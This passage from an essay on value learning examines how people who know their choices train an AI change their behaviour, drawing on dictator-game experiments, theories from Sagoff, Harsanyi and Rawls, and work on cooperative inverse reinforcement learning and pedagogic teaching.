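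Participants in St. Louis played online and saw their partners only as anonymous silhouettes. Some of them were training an AI that only strangers would face, and they still gave up money. At first glance, this counts against the image account, because nobody they knew would learn what they had done.

But the researchers could see every choice, and with so little at stake, even a faint wish to look good might have been enough to change what people chose. De Quidt and colleagues compared five earlier dictator-game studies, four of which varied how anonymous people were to the experimenter, and found an average difference in giving of about 21 per cent. So being anonymous to other players doesn't stop people from wanting to look good to the experimenter. However, the researchers in the AI-training study recorded the control group's choices too. The training group differed only in hearing about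 the AI and seeing the webcam, and the effect survived when the researchers removed the webcam. A wish to look good could explain the shift on its own only if the thought of an AI learning from a choice makes people more self-conscious than the thought of a scientist analysing it.

Comparing people who trained an AI for themselves with people who trained it for others can't settle whether they cared about fairness or their image, because concern for image predicts no clear difference between the two groups. Bénabou and Tirole show that a material reward spoils the reputational value of a good deed, because observers suspect that the person did it for the reward. Someone who trains an AI she will face herself has more money to gain but less reputation, and the reverse is true for someone who trains it for strangers. The two groups' similar rejection rates fit both the possibility that these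 differences cancelled out and the possibility that both groups simply cared about fairness.

In Treiman and colleagues' later experiments on fast and slow thinking, participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a follow-up session. For some participants, these would include their own proposals. Accepting unfair offers paid this group more immediately and also taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they still rejected unfair offers. This is evidence against financial calculation being the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out concern for their image, since rejecting a bad offer on principle can look good even when it loses money.

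In its announcement, the university said participants changed their behaviour "to appear more fair and just". The word "appear" goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not ask about motives. Wanting to look fair is still a plausible part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how large a part.

### Self-image and norms

Even without an audience, people can care about how their choices make them look. Bénabou and Tirole point out that the observer in their model can be the person herself, who later judges her character by what she remembers doing. They cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected someone else. Many who had seemed altruistic chose to stay ignorant and then acted selfishly. Apparently, they cared more about not being knowingly unkind than about how the other person fared.

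This means that even baseline choices reflect some concern with image. A dictator who has never heard of AI training still cares how she sees herself, so her baseline β already includes some self-image concern, which the notice may increase.

It is also not obvious that self-image is a distortion. A woman who would feel ashamed of keeping the whole 10 has a reason to want an assistant that shares the money, even if nobody else finds out. If she would mind the assistant keeping it even when she never learned of it, she cares about the recipient. If she would mind only on finding out, she is concerned about how she sees herself. Her assistant should probably still respect that concern in decisions she will see on her statements, but the concern gives no reason to be generous in decisions she will never see.

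The wish to look fair to other people raises a different problem. A person can look good only by meeting a standard that the audience holds, so a choice made for an audience is evidence of what the chooser thinks others approve of, which may differ from what she approves of herself. Bénabou and Tirole show that the same group can sustain more than one norm, depending on what its members expect each other to do. A community might keep up a norm that few of its members would choose.

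They also describe how Switzerland introduced voting by post, which made voting easier but stopped neighbours from seeing who had turned out. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Some people had evidently been voting to be seen. They may still have believed that citizens ought to vote, and being seen only helped them do what they thought right. Or they may have thought the duty was nonsense and voted to avoid gossip. Turnout figures would be the same in both cases, so a learner that removes the image effect might discard a norm people accept, while one that keeps it might enforce a norm they merely put up with.

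Bénabou and Tirole also cite an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, who put environmental performance near the top of what they wanted in a car and social status near the bottom. They said their neighbours had the opposite priorities. Car dealers' answers fell in between. If the dealers are right, people's accounts of themselves are flattering but partly true, and a learner that ignored them entirely would miss a real concern for the environment.

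### Concealing the training, or correcting for it

If awareness distorts choices, the simplest remedy is not to tell people. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) imagine Alice, who prefers political blog *a* but reads *b* because she knows that someone is tracking her and would rather not reveal her politics. They prove that even if Alice always prefers to reveal less, and her ranking of the blogs themselves doesn't depend on what she reveals, any set of choices she makes is compatible with any ranking of the blogs, because some pattern of privacy concerns would always explain her choices. Choices she makes without knowing about the observer don't have this problem, which, as Cummings and colleagues note, gives observers a reason not to tell her they are watching.

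The theorem covers the worst case, because it places no limit on how strong or odd Alice's privacy concerns may be. Real people are more predictable, and the measured effects of observation are mostly modest, so concealment helps less than the theorem suggests.

Concealing the training also has serious drawbacks. People who don't know that their choices train an AI cannot refuse, and some of them would. If knowing about the training would have changed what they did, that is a sign that the use of their data matters to them, so concealment wrongs the people whose data it is meant to clean. Such secrets also tend to come out, and users may then suspect training everywhere. And if a developer promises that a personal assistant will learn its owner's preferences, it cannot hide the learning from her. People who agree to the training without reading about it, as some participants in *Opting In?*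 did, give the developer nearly the same data as concealment would. The developer should treat that as a reason to doubt their consent, not as a convenient solution.

A milder option is to tell people that some periods will count for training, without saying which. Users can then refuse, and those who agree know that any particular choice probably won't be used. If one week in ten counts, and people adjust their behaviour in proportion to that chance, x in the earlier example falls to 0.1 and the estimated β falls from 0.40 to 0.23. But people may not adjust proportionally. The St. Louis participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers days later, when they knew their choices were no longer training one.

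Analysts who use statistical correction leave the notice in place and try to estimate its effect. Cummings and colleagues propose a model in which Alice's utility from choosing an option is its value to her, minus a separate penalty for each preference that the choice reveals. If penalties can also be negative, the model covers people who enjoy what they reveal, such as a player in a dictator game who wants to look generous. Unlike the general theory, this model can be refuted by observed choices. If adding option *y* to a menu makes Alice switch from *z* to *x*, the model implies that her penalty for revealing that she prefers *z* to *y* is larger than her penalty for revealing that she prefers *x* to *y*. If several switches together implied that a penalty was larger than itself, an analyst would have to reject the model.

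De Quidt and colleagues' method needs fewer assumptions about motives. A developer could ask users to make their choices twice, telling some before the second round that she expects more generosity and others that she expects less. When the researchers tested this, having the same people repeat a task gave limits close to those from separate groups, and only about 5 per cent of people did the opposite of what the researchers asked. The developer would get a range for β instead of a single figure, but that range would account only for the wish to please her. People who reject low offers because they want a fairer AI may not be trying to please anybody.

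A single figure is harder to estimate than a range. In a task where people pressed keys for money, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth about as much as a 20 per cent rise in a piece rate of one cent per 100 points. They also tried to estimate what people believed the experimenters wanted when nobody had told them. On their scale this belief must lie between −1 and 1, but the estimate for the best-paid group was about −6.5, with a very wide margin of error. They had not given that group any of the instructions, so the estimate was an extrapolation.

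Chatbot developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that openly collects people's preferences between language models' answers. The project releases the data so that researchers can study biases, such as a liking for long or neatly formatted answers, and filter or adjust for them. Researchers can compare votes on answers that differ in length or formatting, but they can't compare aware voters with unaware ones, because everyone who votes has come to a site that exists to collect votes.

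A correction also has to aim at some level of visibility, and zero is often the wrong one. De Quidt and colleagues note that a worker's response to pay may include a response to what the employer seems to want, and that a researcher may wish to keep that part in. Much ordinary generosity also happens in front of other people. If an assistant will leave tips while its owner's friends look on, the owner is tipping partly for her reputation, and an estimate that leaves reputation out will lead to tips that embarrass her. The learner should remove reputation from the estimate if the assistant will make private transfers instead. With separate estimates of β and the image term, a developer could set x to match each setting, which a single corrected β doesn't allow.

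## The view that choosing for a policy shows what people think right

Defenders of training-aware choices argue that people who know they are training an AI are answering a different question. A dictator who chooses between a split of 8 and 2 and an equal split of 6 each is deciding only about today's money. The AI will never have to make that particular decision, but it will have to decide how to divide such sums in general. On this view, people who want to correct the training-aware choice wrongly assume that it is a less truthful answer to the same question.

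People often decide a single case differently from how they would set a policy, and they are rarely accused of bias for it. A shop manager may waive a late fee for one tired customer and still write a policy that charges everyone. A programmer building the shop's billing system would follow the written policy. If she had only the waiver to go on, she would get the rule wrong, even if the manager had waived the fee sincerely.

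Mark Sagoff, John Harsanyi and John Rawls each gave a reason for ranking some of a person's preferences above others when a decision affects many people. None of them was writing about training data, and applying their work to an AI is harder to justify than it seems.

### The shopper and the voter

Sagoff, in *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), used himself as an example of inconsistency. He bought drinks in disposable bottles but urged his state senator to outlaw them. He drove too fast but wanted the police to enforce the speed limit. He fixed a couple of traffic tickets, which saved him fifty dollars, and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He wrote that he felt contempt for the interests he acted on as a consumer. A value learner that observed only his shopping and driving would have learned very little about the laws he supported.

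Sagoff was criticizing cost-benefit analysis, which values clean air or a safe workplace by what people would pay for it. He had attended a meeting in Lewiston, New York, near a site where the government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. A speaker told frightened parents that if they knew the facts and decided in a free market, they would choose to live near the waste. The parents were asking whether anyone was entitled to expose them to the danger, not about prices. According to Sagoff, people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves and as citizens to achieve what they think right for the community. He quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who held that the two sets of preferences are inconsistent, so the policy that best fits people's preferences as consumers may not be the one that best fits their preferences as citizens.

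Sagoff would have accepted only part of the argument that the baseline choice is the consumer's, the training-aware choice is the citizen's, and an AI making public decisions should therefore learn from the citizen. He thought of a citizen's view as a judgement, based on reasons that other people can challenge, and he wanted legislators to settle such disagreements by debate and a vote. A learner that converts the citizen's view into a β of 0.45 and averages it with everyone else's treats a claim about what is right as one more want, which is what he objected to in cost-benefit analysis. He was also happy to leave trivial matters, such as the colour of ink in pens, to the market, so on his account an assistant that buys stationery should copy what its owner buys.

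*Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) criticises this division. It argues that the conflict is between two sets of shared values, one about protecting nature and the other about consumption, and that people have to resolve it as citizens. A dictator who keeps the 8 may likewise be acting on a value. She may simply want the money, but she may also believe that people are entitled to what the rules of a game give them. Her baseline choice could then reflect a moral view as much as her aware choice does.

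### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

The economist Harsanyi distinguished more sharply between two kinds of preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). A person's *personal preferences* guide her everyday behaviour and usually give extra weight to herself, her family and her friends. Her *moral preferences* give everyone's interests the same weight, but they guide her thinking only in the "possibly very rare" moments when she forces an impartial attitude on herself.

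A millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it has expressed a personal preference, in Harsanyi's example. To express a moral one, he must choose between social systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either. By the standard theory of choice under risk, he will then pick the system with the highest average utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

The same test applies to the dictator if we treat money as utility. With an even chance of being either player, she can expect 5 from the split of 8 and 2 but 6 from the equal split, so she should choose the equal split. In the utility function that Klockmann and colleagues use, such an impartial chooser has α and β of 0.5. A person could therefore have a personal β of 0.2 and a moral β of 0.5, and a learner that found both numbers might have measured two different things correctly.

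Harsanyi never claimed that knowing about a large audience or a long future makes people think impartially. That is an extra assumption, and a training notice may not have this effect. He also distinguished a person's *manifest preferences*, which she shows in her behaviour, mistakes included, from her *true preferences*, which she would have if she were calm, had all the relevant information and reasoned carefully. This distinction is easy to confuse with the first. A perfectly informed and careful woman may still truly prefer to keep the 8, because correcting her errors needn't make her impartial.

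This matters for any AI that adds up several people's preferences. Harsanyi builds social utility out of people's true *personal* preferences, and impartiality comes in only when he adds them together with equal weights. Suppose Ann answers the moral question impartially, counting her own interests and Bob's at one half each, while Bob answers the personal question and reports only what he wants for himself. If the AI adds the two answers, Bob's interests count for 1.5 and Ann's for 0.5. A developer who wants to add up training-aware choices therefore has to know which question each person was answering.

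### Judgements that deserve more weight

Rawls may offer the best textual support for discounting the baseline choice. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes *considered judgements* as those people make in conditions that favour their sense of justice. Rawls would set aside judgements people make with hesitation, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. The last of these conditions applies to a dictator deciding whether to keep 8.

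But a dictator who knows about the training also has a personal stake, because she can still keep the 8. The people who come closest to passing Rawls's test are the St. Louis responders who gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would face. Their choices may still have been distorted, but probably not by greed.

Rawls also gives a reason not to treat every change under observation as contamination. A person who sees the principles behind her own judgements may decide to change those judgements, whereas an astronomer who dislikes the laws of planetary motion cannot change how the planets move. Rawls thinks the changed judgements describe her sense of justice better. He calls the end state *reflective equilibrium*, in which she has weighed the competing conceptions of justice and has either revised her judgements to fit one of them or held to her first convictions. A training notice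 falls far short of this because it presents no conception of justice, and it may or may not make people think harder.

Rawls's thought experiment, the *original position*, fits AI better in one respect. People in it choose principles by considering what would happen if everyone followed them, and an AI applies its rule to everyone it serves. But people in the original position choose behind a veil of ignorance, which hides even their own attitude to risk, whereas people who train an AI know who they are. The dictators in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment came closest to choosing behind the veil when they might receive the recipient's later payments.

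Even that differs from an impartial choice for other people. The questionnaire study *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) found that people rank distributions by one set of principles when the amounts are their own possible winnings and by another when they are the incomes of different people, and that the differences were systematic across cultures. So a dictator who protects herself against ending up with the small share may be answering a different question from someone deciding what share a stranger should get. A developer who pooled their choices would mix caution about one's own share with judgments about fairness.

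Even perfectly impartial people can disagree about fairness, so an AI learning from them would still have to decide whose view to follow. Suppose it must choose between giving two people 12 and 2, or 6 and 5. Harsanyi's rule favours the first split, which has the higher average (7 against 5.5). Someone who looks first to the worse-off person would favour the second. This is only analogous to Rawls's view, because he meant his principles for the inequalities of a whole society, not for small sums in a laboratory. Under the utility function used earlier, the person with the larger share would prefer the second split only if their β were above two thirds.

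### How the same values can produce a different choice

People who are told that their choices will train an AI may choose differently because those choices now have different effects, while their values stay the same.

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game is offered $2, which she loses if she rejects the offer. If nobody is learning from her and she has no wish to punish the proposer, she accepts. Now suppose that rejecting has a 30 per cent chance of teaching an AI to raise 50 later offers to other people by $2 each, and that she values each extra dollar they receive at 10 cents. She then values the expected gain from rejecting at 0.3 × 50 × $2 × 0.10, or $3, which is more than the $2 she gives up, so she rejects.

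She valued a stranger's dollar at 10 cents of her own before she heard about the AI, and she still does. A learner that interpreted her rejection as envy would be wrong, because her rejection came from mild goodwill towards people she will never meet.

The result depends heavily on *pivotality*, the chance that one person's data changes what the trained AI does.

| Chance that her rejection changes the AI | Later offers affected | Expected gain, as she values it | Worth giving up $2? |
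|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | $3.00 | Yes |
| 20% | 50 | $2.00 | She is indifferent |
| 0.1% | 50 | $0.01 | No |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | $10.00 | Yes |

If her chance is one in a thousand and only 50 offers are at stake, she gives up $2 for an expected gain of 1 cent. Her rejection would then look *expressive*, meaning that she does it for what it stands for rather than for what it will achieve. She might also have overestimated her influence. The St. Louis participants didn't know how the AI learned, so they couldn't work out how much influence they had. It is therefore impossible to tell from their choices alone whether they were making a sensible investment in other people's offers or a gesture.

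The last row of the table matters for commercial systems, where one trainer among very many has little influence but the system may make a vast number of decisions. The number of decisions can make up for the small influence, so having little influence doesn't by itself make it pointless to choose something that requires a sacrifice.

By the same reasoning, Sagoff seems less divided than he thought. Returning one bottle is a nuisance that keeps one bottle out of a landfill, while a law puts the same nuisance on him but keeps out millions. A man with a steady but fairly weak concern about litter would buy disposable bottles and support the ban, as Sagoff did. This doesn't explain everything on his list, since someone who speeds while wanting the police to slow down other drivers may just want an exception for himself.

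A choice that takes effort and has almost no chance of mattering can also make sense as part of a rule that everyone in the same position should follow. Harsanyi imagines a ballot on an important measure with 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents, where voting is a minor inconvenience. If each supporter votes only when her own vote is likely to decide the result, she will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote. Most stay at home and the measure fails. If the supporters instead ask which rule they should all follow, they all vote and the measure passes.

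An AI might likewise raise its offers only if most of its trainers reject the low ones. A single rejection would then almost certainly have no effect, but a thousand together would raise the offers. A trainer who rejects $2 because she thinks all trainers should follow that rule is still making a policy-level choice, even though her own influence is close to zero. But the rule has to be worth following. If 1,000 trainers each give up $2 to raise 50 later offers by $2, they give up $2,000 to add a total of $100 to those offers. With 50,000 later offers, the same sacrifice adds $100,000.

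### One trainer among a hundred

People may not reason this way. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested what dictators do when they have less influence on an algorithm. They used the same game as in their study of future pairs, with 30 choices followed by a 31st that the algorithm made. Every dictator again knew about the training.

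In the Full Pivotality condition, the algorithm learned only from the dictator whose pair it would affect. The 34 people in this condition also formed the Baseline condition of the other study. In No Pivotality, the algorithm pooled the dictator's choices with those of 99 earlier dictators, so she supplied 1 per cent of the data. In Shared Pivotality, she and one earlier dictator each supplied half the data, and the algorithm decided for both of their pairs. In Full Pivotality-Others, she was the only trainer of an algorithm that decided for a different pair, while another dictator's choices determined her payment in round 31.

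| Condition | Dictators | Her share of the data | Selfish choices | Selfish choices when interests conflicted | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 100% | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 100%, for another pair | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 50% | 77.3% | 80.1% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 1% | 79.2% | 80.3% | −0.05 | 0.25 |

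Dictators with less influence were more selfish. Where interests conflicted, the share of selfish choices rose from 66 per cent with full influence to 80 per cent with a hundredth of that influence (p = 0.019). β fell from 0.39 to 0.25, which means that a dictator who is ahead would pay at most about 34 cents, down from about 65, to give the other player a euro.

The Full Pivotality-Others condition provides evidence against a partly financial explanation, in which dictators with little influence take more now to make up for no longer being able to affect what the algorithm pays them. Dictators in that condition had no influence over their own payment in round 31, yet they were about as generous as those who did. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that shared responsibility gives people an excuse to be selfish.

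Dictators in Shared Pivotality seem to have treated somebody else's involvement as an excuse, rather than calculating how much their training would affect payments. They had half the influence over their own pair, but they gained half the influence over a second pair, which received half the usual payment. By a rough count, their training still had three quarters of its original effect on the money at stake, compared with 1 per cent in No Pivotality. Yet the two groups behaved almost identically.

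The evidence is moderate. Each group had about 30 dictators, and both main comparisons use the same reference group of 34 people. Once the researchers adjusted for age, gender, field of study and semester, the differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The separate Full Pivotality-Others group gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the reference group was generous by chance.

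The experiment gives reason to doubt that ordinary training data reveals people's moral views, since most commercial AI learns from a great many people. Users who understand this may choose more like the dictators with 1 per cent of the influence than like those with all of it. Telling users that their choices train an AI could make them feel responsible, but knowing that millions of others train the same system could remove that feeling. Because the experiment had no uninformed group, it cannot show whether the students' β of 0.25 is higher or lower than it would have been if they had not known about the training.

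Klockmann and colleagues recommend building explicit ethical guidelines into machines instead of simply adding up revealed preferences. They also recommend making each contributor's responsibility clear. A developer could, for instance, ask people to choose as if their answer alone would set the AI's behaviour. But the dictators in the Full Pivotality group actually had that power, and asking people to imagine it may have less effect.

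### Programming a machine and driving it yourself

Some experiments compare people who act for themselves with people who program a machine to act for them. Programming a machine is closer to choosing a policy than playing a dictator game is, because a program is a rule.

In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) gave people choices in which their own comfort conflicted with the good of the environment. Participants cooperated more when programming autonomous vehicles than when driving themselves. The researchers' explanation is that the immediate selfish reward stands out less to people writing a program, so they give more weight to wider goals. This is good evidence for the policy-level view, since the conflict of interests is the same in both cases and the only difference is whether the person is acting or setting a rule.

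*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found something similar in a game where members of a group must contribute to a common effort or risk a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their play to artificial agents. The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people, so at least some of the cooperation happened despite that expectation.

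But delegation doesn't always improve behaviour. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. People were more likely to try to get the machine to cheat when they could set it a broad goal or choose the examples it would learn from, rather than tell it exactly what to do.

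The second of those methods, supplying examples and letting the machine draw the conclusion, is close to value learning. It lets a person choose a policy without thinking about what she is asking for, which she can't avoid if she has to write "report a higher number than the true one". So the advantage that de Melo and colleagues found may come from having to settle on a rule explicitly, and it may not carry over to people whose ordinary choices happen to train an AI. The games also differ in whether people were tempted to lie for money or to decline to cooperate, and no single experiment has varied both the method of instruction and the type of temptation.

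### Generosity that costs nothing

Sceptics suspect that people support noble policies because doing so costs them little. Suppose an online service asks its users to vote on whether an AI should give $20 of each user's money to charity. A woman whose vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the outcome faces an expected cost of 2 cents. If voting yes gives her even 5 cents' worth of satisfaction, she will vote yes, so her vote is weak evidence that she wants to give $20.

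This seems to conflict with the Frankfurt results, where people with less influence became more selfish, but a dictator and a voter face different costs for being generous. A dictator gives up the same money today however much influence she has over the AI, so when her influence falls, she does less good through the AI at the same cost. A voter pays only if the policy passes, so less influence also lowers her expected cost. Diluting people's influence should therefore make them look worse in data from costly choices and better in data from polls and ratings. A developer who combines the two kinds of data can't assume that the errors will cancel out.

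People can approve of a policy for self-driving cars and still be unwilling to live under it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked people about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. As Klockmann and colleagues summarise it, people preferred such cars only when they were not the ones driving. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* models such cases as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. In that situation, someone may reasonably favour a rule that binds everybody and refuse to follow it alone. But it is hard to defend the respondents this way, because they also disapproved of regulation that would have imposed the rule on everyone.

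*Risk of Injury* notes that earlier work on self-driving cars relied on hypothetical scenarios and virtual-reality simulations. Participants' answers in that work did not affect their own safety. When dictators made choices that cost them real money, they trained an algorithm for another pair much as they trained one for themselves, so the double standard did not appear. The standard errors are consistent with a gap of up to about 8 percentage points in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest double standard.

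This probably wasn't impartiality, though. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that the dictators may have felt some kinship with the other pair's dictator, who would profit from a selfish algorithm. Dictators in the Full Pivotality-Others group also chose selfishly more often when they expected others to be selfish. They predicted what an algorithm trained on other dictators would choose in three test cases. On the fitted line, those who predicted no selfish choices chose selfishly about 49 per cent of the time, and those who predicted three did so about 90 per cent of the time. They may have been willing to be fair only if others were, or assumed that other people were like themselves.

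### Other people's money

People may choose sincerely, and at some sacrifice, about things that are not theirs to decide. Suppose a woman trains her own assistant to give more to charity than she usually does. She is setting a standard for herself, and she can change it if she regrets it. If she trains the assistant for strangers instead, she is deciding what will happen to their money, and they may not share her ideals.

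In their introduction, Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They argue that the stronger desire need not be morally more important, because what Mr A reads is his own affair, unlike what Ms B reads. If a recommender system treated every choice people made knowing it would train the system as an equally good guide to policy, Mr A's disapproval would count against recommending the book to Ms B. This is possible because a policy-level choice reaches beyond the chooser's own affairs, which is also its main attraction.

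Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them, but he excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, from social utility. This exclusion would filter out the preferences of the users who taught Microsoft's Tay to be racist. But a learner that applied it mechanically and misclassified the St. Louis rejections as envy would also discard the choices of people who were trying to make the AI fair.

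Developers could also select the people they learn from. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (Hagendorff, 2020) proposes training on data from the group that is most competent or "morally versed" for a given task, rather than on everyone's behaviour. This goes well beyond Rawls, who set aside judgements made in bad conditions but assumed that everyone of sufficient age and intellectual capacity has a sense of justice. Someone would have to decide who counts as morally versed. Hagendorff also reports that people's social position strongly affects how they use technology and the data they leave behind, so a filter on behaviour could easily favour the well-off.

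Whose choices should count depends on who bears the result. If an assistant spends its owner's money, there is a strong case for following the policy she chooses for it, provided she would accept living with that policy. If an algorithm allocates donor hearts, no patient's private preference can decide how it should work. Judgements about the policy are the right kind of evidence, but they should come from the people it covers. The case for relying on policy judgements is weakest when an AI spends one person's money according to what a stranger thought admirable. The developer would do better to learn how the owner wants to spend it.

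## The view that people who know they are training an AI should be read as teachers

A woman making coffee for herself does it in as few steps as she can. When she shows a robot how to make it, she may also open the cupboard where she keeps the spare coffee and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. She wants the same coffee both times, but a robot that doesn't take into account that she is teaching might conclude that she values opening the cupboard for its own sake.

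The coffee lesson comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which argues that people behave differently when teaching a machine than when just doing a task. If that is right, knowing they are training an AI can change how people express a value without changing the value itself. Removing that change as bias would discard what they were trying to teach, but taking their choices at face value could lead to misreading it.

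### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe a game between a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. That reward depends on θ, one or more numbers that represent the human's preferences and that only she knows. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and narrows it by watching her. Because they share the reward, the robot does better by learning what she wants and she does better by teaching it, so the game needs no separate goal for teaching or learning.

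In their example, the two players make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way, and that began by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the midpoint, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own turn is worth 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

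By the same arithmetic, making one of each teaches the robot better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do it only at exactly 0.5. The example proves that when a robot assumes a person is an expert who simply gets the best result on her own turn, acting that way is not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption.

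The same thing can happen when people divide money. A dictator whose β is 0.32 slightly prefers the 8 and 2 split to 6 each. If she takes it, an assistant given only that β lies between 0 and 1 will infer that hers is below one third, and will estimate about 0.17 if it uses the middle of the remaining range. It will then be much stingier on her behalf than she would be. She may do better to choose 6 each, even though she values that split 0.08 less. A learner that corrected this choice back to her baseline would return to 0.17 instead of 0.32, while one that took it at face value would wrongly put her β above one third.

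Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human moving through a grid while a robot tried to learn which areas she valued. When she acted as an expert, she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. She visited other good areas on the way when she was instructing the robot. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot did better on every measure after the instructive routes.

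The robot was easiest to teach when it expected a moderate amount of error from the human. If it expected perfect choices, many different preferences predicted the same route, so the human couldn't show the robot which ones were theirs. If it expected random choices, it learned nothing.

All of this concerns ideal players. To play the best pair of strategies, the human and the robot must agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible.

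### How people behave when they teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper they first presented in 2016, tested whether real people teach in this way. (Mark Ho, the lead author, is not the Ho of the St. Louis team.) In their model, a teacher imagines an observer who thinks she is just doing the task. She works out what the observer would conclude from each route she could take, and she favours routes that would leave the observer most confident of the right answer:

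Probability of showing route j = P(R | j)^c / sum of P(R | j′)^c over all routes j′

P(R | j) is the probability the observer would assign to the true reward R after seeing route j. When c is 0, the teacher picks a route at random, and as c grows, she becomes more likely to pick the most informative one. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. Both are samples of even numbers, but a learner who saw only the first would probably think the rule was "the number 2".

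In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves, when the partner hadn't been told where the goal was. Both groups finished at the goal, which revealed it whichever route they took. Even so, those showing a partner the goal took the route that best distinguished it from the others on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

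The second experiment used a harder lesson. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible combinations. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing how to do it wandered across several safe colours and returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups won about the same number of points because safe tiles carried no penalty.

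Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. So teaching can improve the data even when the algorithm doesn't account for it.

This is good evidence that people adjust what they do when they want someone to learn from it. It is less direct evidence about people training an AI, because these participants believed they were teaching another person. They also gave up no money to teach, whereas the St. Louis responders had to turn money down.

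### Four pairings of person and robot

A developer still has to decide whether to tell the learner that people may be teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) addresses this by pairing two kinds of person with two kinds of robot. The *literal* human, H0, does whatever best achieves her goal now, and the literal robot, R0, assumes it is learning from H0. The *pedagogic* human, H1, chooses what will best teach R0, and the pedagogic robot, R1, assumes it is learning from H1.

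A robot might watch someone walk to her destination and try to work out whether people are allowed to walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed, and the two routes are otherwise equally good. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that she can.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is fine, then sees her take the pavement. The literal robot lowers that probability to one third, while the pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine.

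Suppose the robot must then decide whether to cross the grass itself, gaining 4 if the grass is fine and losing 1 if it isn't. A one-third chance that the grass is fine is enough to justify crossing, so the literal robot crosses whatever the person did, while the pedagogic robot crosses only if the person crossed.

| Person | Robot | Gain if grass is fine | Gain if grass is off limits | Average |
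|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic (H1) | Pedagogic (R1) | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic (H1) | Literal (R0) | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal (H0) | Literal (R0) | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal (H0) | Pedagogic (R1) | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the pairings come in this order in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff, U:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes three lines:

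- U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is by definition the best response to H1.
- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is by definition the best response to H0.

It follows that taking people's choices literally when they are teaching works at least as well as interpreting their choices as lessons when they are not. If people who know about the training do teach, telling them about it and taking their choices literally is safer than not telling them and interpreting their choices as lessons.

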